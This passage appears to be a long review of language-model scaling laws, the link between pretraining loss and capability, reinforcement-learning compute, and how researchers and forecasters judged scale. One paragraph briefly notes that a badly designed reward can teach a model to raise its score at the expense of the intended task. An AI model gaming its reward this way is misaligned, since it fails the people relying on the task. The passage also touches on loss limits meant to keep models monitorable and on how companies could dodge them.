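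Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate the best score a developer could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that 98% of models with that compute stay below. For 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than Chinchilla used, this score was 83% on a test of following exact instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on difficult science questions. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next few months. The limits held well on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding them in mathematics because developers were getting more out of the same compute.

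These checks covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so they tested whether the limits held over time, not whether anyone could forecast how a larger model would perform. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. The share of models the limits covered was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a single limit that ignored compute.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the training runs of 144 models to forecast task scores, instead of using a formula. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the model's scores on 66 tasks over the rest of that run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula, which predicts a score from the loss, had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. A perfect forecast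 of loss would therefore still have left a sizeable error in the scores. The formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

Their network gets part of its advantage from using the probability of each token instead of the average, since two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different things. However, it forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, which is easier than forecasting a model before its training starts.

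Some forecasts leave out compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the estimated ability of models has risen in a straight line over time. This trend can help predict how capable next year's models will be in general, but not which new things they will be able to do.

### OpenAI's abilities by loss

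Loss may largely determine a model's abilities without revealing what they are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining text is the same, even where nobody could have named those abilities in advance. OpenAI's record is an example at the largest scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described what the company's models could do at several values of log-perplexity on its own code. The second column below converts each value into the geometric mean probability of the correct next token:

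| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully by writing out the steps |
| about 0.76 (2026) | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Even at OpenAI, which had forecast GPT-4's loss, it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. The values are not exact thresholds, because the table was compiled afterwards from a handful of models, and post-training also improved between them.

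The ability in mathematics did not come as a complete surprise either. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the models began to solve them in quick succession. Its researchers kept trying, so they evidently thought that a model might one day succeed, but they had no way to tell which model it would be.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

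## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Practitioners with more compute no longer have to put all of it into pretraining. They can also train the model for longer with reinforcement learning, or let the finished model reason for longer on each answer. The scaling laws from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams cover only pretraining, so practitioners can't use them to predict how much either would help.

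A model with 70 billion parameters does two operations per parameter for each token, so it uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. It uses 32 times as much if it first writes 15,500 tokens of reasoning. Both amounts are tiny compared with the compute used for training, but they recur with every question.

### Accuracy and time spent answering

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. In both charts, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI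 left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not calculate how many points each doubling added.

OpenAI also reported in the announcement that o1 got 74% of the problems right with one attempt at each, and 83% when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 64 takes six doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.5 points on average.

A straight line like this can arise if someone can recognise a correct solution. Suppose a third of the problems need about 10 attempts, a third about 100 and a third about 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve another third, so equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of accuracy. The line must eventually end, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the model may have no chance of solving some of the problems.

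### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, included the ceiling in their formula. In each step of their basic training procedure, a model tried 48 mathematics problems 16 times each and received a reward for every correct answer. The procedure then made attempts more likely if their reward was above the average for that problem, and less likely if it was below. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

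They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 1 for B and 4,000 GPU-hours for C_mid (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip), the formula gives:

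| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% | |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 points |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 6.7 points |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 points |
| 32,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 points |
| 64,000 | 57.6% | 2.1 points |

Someone who measured only the first 16,000 GPU-hours could easily mistake the curve for a straight line like OpenAI's and so expect far too much from the next two doublings.

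Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in the whole study. In the longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the very beginning, and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both models' later scores on held-out problems followed the predictions closely.

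These extrapolations span only one and about one and a half doublings of compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss over at least ten. Each also forecasts the rest of a run that was already going well. Some of the training methods in the study became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted to the early part of a run would not predict this.

Engineering choices seem to matter more here than in pretraining, where Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a network's shape hardly affected the loss. The programs that generated answers and those that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for each token. Using more precise numbers in the network's final layer fixed this and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curve is right, extra compute could not have made up for this mismatch. Several popular techniques that practitioners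 believed would raise the ceiling mostly changed how fast the model approached it. As in pretraining, the method that looked better at small scale was not always better at large scale.

The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, notes that the larger model overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So the effect of doubling reinforcement learning compute depends partly on how much the company spent on pretraining.

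In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well curves that level off and straight lines on a logarithmic axis predicted the later part of a run. The extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also changed the performance of two models, Qwen and Gemma, in opposite directions on many other tasks. An engineer who can predict how much her model will improve at mathematics may therefore not know whether it will get better or worse at something else.

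### A budget that can jump once

Reinforcement learning at first used a very small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Suppose a company starts with DeepSeek's proportions, doubles its total training compute and puts the whole increase into reinforcement learning. If pretraining takes 100 units, reinforcement learning goes from 3.75 units to 107.5, almost 29 times as much. Doubling the total again in the same way multiplies reinforcement learning by only 2.9. The early growth was so fast because the starting amount was so small, and a company can't repeat it. Anyone who extends the gains of those first years in a straight line is assuming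 that reinforcement learning compute can keep growing at the early rate.

### Different abilities at the same loss

In the article of 4 December 2026 that made Anthropic's loss curve public, Kaplan also compared both companies' losses with a measure of what the finished models could do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the article, gives these figures among others:

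| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

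*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so nobody can compare a Claude model's loss with a GPT model's.

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between them best fits the results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page describing Anthropic's version, the method can combine private and public benchmarks and compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Like IQ points, the index's points have no natural size, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale need not mean the same as one at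 the top.

Epoch AI's own scores for o1 (142.7) and o3 (147.1) are close to Kaplan's values in the table. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or more than three and a half years at the slower one. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.002 between the same two models.

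Lower loss helped GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, score 10 points more than GPT-4o. But o3 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss. This gap doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because o3 also uses far more compute to answer. Similarly, most of the rise among the three Claude Sonnet models came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of them that could reason at length before answering.

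Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss curve has a long flat stretch, which lasted from June 2024 to February 2025. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. From then until the internal model of November 2026, it fell about twice as fast, at roughly 0.043 a year, though comparing a released model with an unreleased one probably exaggerates the difference. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI, so whatever sped up pretraining there seems to have had a much smaller effect at Anthropic.

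### What loss can and can't measure

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he disagrees with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki about using it to limit AI development. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on levels of loss they would not go below until they could understand and monitor their models better. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

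Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, and then recover the lost quality during reinforcement learning. The company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to increase its score at the expense of the intended task.

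Pachocki had already conceded part of this, writing in OpenAI's article that reasoning step by step raises a model's abilities drastically without lowering its loss. But he still holds that later training only harnesses what pretraining has created, and says that GPT-4's skill at such reasoning led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. On this view, o3's abilities were already latent in a model with a loss of about 0.90.

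Cheng and colleagues offer some support for Pachocki's view. In their experiments, reinforcement learning often raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This would be expected if training made the model favour a few of its existing strategies. The average number of approaches it took to each question also fell, from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have found it. On a planning task called BoxNet, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

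Even if Pachocki is right, a forecaster who knows the loss also needs to know how much latent ability later training will draw out. 机器之心 adds that OpenAI's capability scores have not sped up as much as its pretraining since early 2026, so a given fall in loss doesn't raise scores by a fixed number of points.

Total training compute may be an even worse guide than loss. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in method. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training text and for reinforcement learning. So a company can double its compute and use all the extra to find better methods,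 without making any training run larger.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could use the scale of pretraining to roughly predict a new model's abilities. Lawmakers in California and New York relied on this approach when they set the threshold for their rules on advanced models at 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of the 2026 Claude models did not reach.

### Who expected the change

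On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the loss record that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size. A practitioner who knew the pretraining law perfectly could therefore still have misjudged those years. She might have expected companies to keep lowering the loss quickly, which was too optimistic, or expected abilities to stall along with the loss, which was badly wrong.

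Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies made the first mistake. In December 2024 Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarised press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini fell short of the company's expectations. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. These accounts were anonymous, and they don't show whether the models missed their predicted loss or reached it but were less useful than hoped.

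The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports. It said that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved with scale as expected, and that the company chose to use it to generate training data and judge answers for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, Anthropic's engineers had predicted the large model's performance correctly, and outsiders were wrong to take the lack of a release as a sign of failure. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored higher than 3.5 at the same loss, which is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

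Some practitioners anticipated the change. Noam Brown had worked on poker programs, which play much better when they have time to compute before each move. On joining OpenAI in July 2023, more than a year before o1, Brown announced a plan to make such methods general and suggested that success might one day produce language models a thousand times better than GPT-4. This is some evidence that practitioners have special insight, although Brown was expressing a hope about a research programme and gave no date or probability. Other researchers surely had equally confident hopes for methods that failed, and hardly anyone remembers those.

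Brown's expectation came from experience with games, and no scaling law for language models predicted it. Reasoning models also may not explain the whole change. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best capability score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI introduced o1. Either the estimated date is too early or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

Progress in pretraining then picked up again, and OpenAI's loss began to fall rapidly in early 2026. Raschka welcomed the published record as evidence from inside a leading company that pretraining had not plateaued. An engineer who expected little more from pretraining because of the disappointments of 2024 would have been wrong again.

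## What the field believed about scale

People who gave up on pretraining in 2024 repeated an old mistake. For decades, textbooks taught that a network with too many parameters would do badly on new examples, and researchers kept doubting larger models long after experience had begun to contradict this. Some enthusiasts correctly predicted that scale would improve models, but they were wrong about what the improvements would be.

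### The fear of overfitting

A model with too few parameters can't capture the patterns in its training data, while one with too many can overfit, meaning that it also learns accidents in the data, such as wrong labels. In the textbook picture, the error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows, first falling and then rising, and the modeller's job is to choose the size with the lowest error.

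By the late 2010s many practitioners had stopped following this advice. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes a common rule in deep learning of choosing a network large enough to fit every training example easily. Such networks often did very well, although according to the textbook they should have failed. To find out why, Belkin and colleagues trained increasingly large models on small sets of handwritten digits and plotted the error on new digits against the number of parameters.

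One series of experiments used a simplified network that computes random features of each picture, and training only sets the weight of each feature. With 10,000 training pictures, the error followed the textbook U at first as features were added, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could only just fit all the pictures and was useless for telling digits apart. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

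They called this double descent. An ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 pictures of digits gave a curve of the same shape. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each pairing of a picture with one of the ten possible digits. A network with only about 50 units in its middle layer has that many parameters.

At the peak, the network is just large enough to fit every training example, so training has to settle for whatever solution fits, even a contorted one. A larger network has many solutions that fit equally well, and training tends to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points. Their measure of the size of the weights was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

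Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that modern deep networks behave the same way. Their best-known chart, which appears in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), comes from image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the pictures deliberately mislabelled. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect is most prominent with wrong labels and weaker if training stops early. Nakkiran's follow-up, *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), describes another result from the same experiments, that more data can make a network worse. A larger dataset is harder to fit, so adding examples can move a network that was past the peak back onto it. A practitioner whose network was near the peak could therefore have been wrong even about whether a doubling would help.

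Double descent appears around the point where a model can just fit its training data perfectly, and large language models rarely get near that point. GPT-3 had fewer parameters than training tokens and saw most of its text at most once, so it could not fit its training data perfectly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in the scaling studies by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams. Double descent matters here mainly because it showed that the textbook rule that models with too many parameters generalize poorly was wrong for large networks, and that practitioners who ignored the rule had been right without being able to say why.

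Double descent was not new. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before its rediscovery and shows that it also occurs in simple linear models. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites physics papers from 1989 and 1990, but textbooks had not incorporated their findings.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin". He thought researchers miss this because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same money buys 2.8 times as much by the end of a three-year project, and building in human knowledge may well help more than that. After twenty years, the same money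 buys about a thousand times as much.

Sutton's evidence came from four fields:

- In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, and many of them dismissed it as brute force.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. Some twenty years after the chess match, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
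- In speech recognition, systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, programmers wrote rules for finding edges and other features by hand, and networks that learned their own features replaced them.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the networks that had succeeded in vision contain a good deal of human design. They are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter across the whole picture, because their designers knew that moving an object within a picture doesn't change what it is. On this view, people were now applying their ingenuity to designing networks and choosing data instead of writing rules. Later measurements give Brooks some support. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach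 and colleagues could account for came from replacing one network design with another, and Patel and Han credited better training text with a larger gain than better training recipes.

The lesson also doesn't specify which general method to scale. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, but one automated search for better network designs produced the Evolved Transformer, whose advantage didn't last as models grew. Sutton chose his four examples already knowing that the methods that used more compute had done better in each. The lesson may still be correct over decades, which is all Sutton claimed for it, but researchers can't use it to predict what the next doubling of compute will do.

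### How people received GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could often do a task nobody had trained it to do if the user put a few solved examples in the prompt.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote the best-known account of what happened next. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay later revised, describes remarkably little interest from researchers and a good deal of snide dismissal. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern summed up the consensus of spring 2020 with the title of a blog post that called GPT-3 a disappointing paper. Within half a year, Gwern adds, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along.

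In the blog post, nostalgebraist (2020), who worked with language models, agreed that bigger models would be better, but argued that everyone had known this since GPT-2, so a still bigger model was no fundamental advance. nostalgebraist did doubt that the model was really learning from the examples in its prompt, because on one set of tests it did better with one example than with none but hardly improved with more. In the comments, nostalgebraist predicted that people would always prefer to train a model for their own task. That was wrong for most users, who within a few years were typing instructions to a general model.

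Opinion was divided even beneath the post. The most upvoted reply, by Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that OpenAI had in effect predicted that scaling up GPT-2 would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. (The forum was LessWrong, whose readers took an unusual interest in AI, so the votes say little about researchers in general.)

The quiet ended in July, when OpenAI began to let selected outsiders try GPT-3. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* reported great excitement on social media, though its headline also called the model completely mindless. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that hundreds of media outlets had covered the model by August, but they themselves thought it had no idea what it was talking about. Zimmermann, in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*,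 counts OpenAI's own chief executive among the critics of the hype.

Gwern is right that many specialists underrated GPT-3, but "consensus" is too strong a word. Some of the people who were unimpressed had correctly foreseen that scaling would continue to work, but they misjudged how much the resulting abilities would matter. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist predicted that people would make wonderful new things with larger models, but that the models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. By 2026 OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics, though they had also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which the post was not about.

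Gwern was also surprised, having expected the improvement to start levelling off before 100 billion parameters. The essay overstates the change in loss, saying that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by about a quarter, though the two figures come from different text. Gwern answered "Not that I know of" both to whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did and to whether anyone knew what a larger model would learn.

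### The people who bet on scale

Gwern's essay does name a few people who had believed in scale when most of the field didn't. They had quite different reasons.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the falling price of computers with estimates of the computing power of animal brains, and predicted in 1998 that machines costing about $1,000 would reach a level between lizards and mice in the 2010s and rival humans in the 2020s. Gwern thinks these dates are holding up well. But the brain estimates are very rough, and today's leading models train on clusters that cost many thousands of times more than $1,000, so part of the agreement may be luck.

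Moravec also expected the engineers who knew advanced robots best to be the last to credit them with minds. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, in which Kasparov reported signs of a mind. Its engineers knew exactly how much faster it was than other machines, but they understood too little chess to appreciate how differently it played.

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom, and later co-founded OpenAI. In remarks that Gwern quotes, he says the ideas already existed but the field had lacked data, compute and finally "conviction" that combining them would work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, has traced the same belief to work on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014, where larger networks and more recordings kept improving the results.

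Jared Kaplan, a physicist, had the firmest basis for his beliefs about scale, because he and his colleagues had measured its effect on loss. GPT-3's loss turned out to be close to the curve they had fitted to much smaller models. But they were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data.

All these people except Moravec built networks for a living, which counts in favour of practitioners, but so did most of those who disagreed with them. Skill in building networks evidently didn't decide who was right. In Gwern's reading, DeepMind and Google Brain had the money, chips and staff to build GPT-3 first but didn't believe in scale as OpenAI did. DeepMind thought it still had to find the right algorithms, and Google Brain was too practical and focused on the short term for such an expensive gamble.

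It's also easy to find people in hindsight who seem to have predicted what would work. If a hundred research groups each stake everything on a different idea, and each idea has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will seem to have known in advance. OpenAI had less to lose than its rivals. Gwern notes that it could never have competed with DeepMind by using DeepMind's approach, so a long shot was a sensible choice.

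Predictions recorded in advance and graded later are better evidence, and Gwern has published some. In 2022 Gwern expected video generation to advance quickly and the parameter counts of dense models to stop growing after Google's PaLM. Gwern also expected fear of bad publicity to keep large companies from giving the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT came out about six months later and its rivals hurried to follow, and Gwern now considers this prediction the most important miss. Another forecast, that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, was still unproven in 2025. Overall, Gwern was right about the general trend but had a mixed record on its consequences.

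### What researchers said in surveys

Famous researchers and blog posts are a poor sample of a field's opinion. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who study natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The analysis covers 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these, 73% worked in universities and 58% were in the United States.

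One statement put the case for scale in a strong form. It supposed compute and data "that could come to exist this century" and held that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient" for the field's purposes, which it defined as being able to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents said whether they agreed, and then guessed how many of their colleagues would:

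| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Models trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought belief in scale was common among their peers, but five out of six who took a side disagreed with the claim. Respondents who called themselves completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

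Half of the respondents also thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, since even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to take clear inspiration from that work.

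These answers suggest that typical academic researchers expected much less from scale than the people training the largest models did. The answers don't prove that the 83% were wrong, because the statement covers a whole century and "any important" problem, and it allows only techniques that existed in 2022. Companies have changed their methods a great deal since then.

Doubts about scale were still widespread in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. It asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. TechSpot reported that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

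TechSpot presented the 76% figure as the opinion of all 475 respondents. But AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies. The 76% therefore probably comes from a smaller group with a special interest in the subject. The question's wording is also ambiguous. Two people who agree about the future could answer differently if one sees reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a current approach and the other sees it as a new idea.

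### Predictions that scaling would stop

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws are observed regularities and might not last, that loss doesn't measure understanding, and that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts.

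Marcus's general points were reasonable. Loss is an incomplete measure, fitted curves do bend, and a power law has diminishing returns from the start. Truthfulness is still a problem, and AAAI reported in 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about solving it soon. His prediction of a wall was worse. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better at reasoning, and models kept improving at it until they could produce new mathematics. Marcus has since argued that the best systems, which use tools such as code interpreters, are the hybrids he recommended. That is partly fair, but those systems also depend on much stronger language models than existed in 2022.

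In late 2024, the press reported disappointing training runs, and many readers concluded that scaling was over. At a conference that December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing and the supply of text was not ("we have but one internet"). This seemed right for about a year, until OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall rapidly in 2026. Readers who had concluded that pretraining would bring little further improvement were wrong. Sutskever's own prediction is difficult to refute because it was about pretraining "as people knew it", and companies now select their text more carefully and use models to generate some of it.

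In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that an age of research was beginning again, only with much bigger computers. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He expected the current approach to keep improving for a while but not to produce a system that learns as well as a person. By then he ran a company with far less compute than OpenAI, so he had a reason to hope that ideas would matter more than scale.

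Evidence from the following year partly supported him. Pretraining loss and model abilities both improved faster than one would expect in a slowdown. But OpenAI attributed the fall in loss to long-term research as well as compute, which is roughly what someone expecting an age of research would have predicted.

### The case for alternatives

Researchers who look for alternatives to scaling mostly accept that larger models will keep improving, but argue that these models will still lack something. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to work on systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world.

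The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI makes a version of this argument. People rarely write down the everyday knowledge they all share, so a model can't learn it from text. Video contains more of it, but watching alone doesn't teach a model how to act. A robot can test what causes what, for example by pushing a cup to see whether it falls, while a passive learner mostly picks up correlations. Of the respondents who chose this topic, 75% thought that having a body was important for the future of AI research, though people who choose to answer questions about robots are likely to think so.

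Sutskever puts more weight on how much data the models need. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, about ten thousand times as much. If people can learn from so little, a better method must exist, and finding it might help more than several more doublings of compute. A sceptic can reply that evolution did some of the learning in advance and that children also see, touch and move. The comparison shows that there is room for a better method, but not how to find one.

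Sutton has also become a critic of language models. In 2025 he told Patel that they depend heavily on human knowledge, because they learn by imitating human writing, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Many people had cited *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling language models, but Sutton thought the models might prove to be another example of the mistake the essay describes.

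The progress of the leading companies can't easily settle this argument, because none of them has only scaled up. Between 2020 and 2026 they also changed the ratio of parameters to training text, the training data, the optimizer and the amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. LeCun could credit these changes for any abilities of the 2026 models that he didn't expect, and a believer in scale could reply that none of the changes would have achieved much on the computers of 2020.

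## Scored forecasts by experts, outsiders and trend lines

It will take years to learn whether the researchers who doubted scale in the 2022 and 2025 opinion surveys were right, but forecasts with a number and a date can be checked much sooner. Since 2016, several groups have collected such forecasts from AI researchers, and some have put the same questions to outsiders. We can therefore test whether people who build neural networks forecast progress better than outsiders. For some questions, we can also compare both groups with a line drawn through past results.

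The outsiders with the best records are superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on subjects such as politics and economics. They are good at forecasting in general but know less about the technology than the researchers do.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences three times. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, present the two later surveys and compare them with the one from 2016:

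| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
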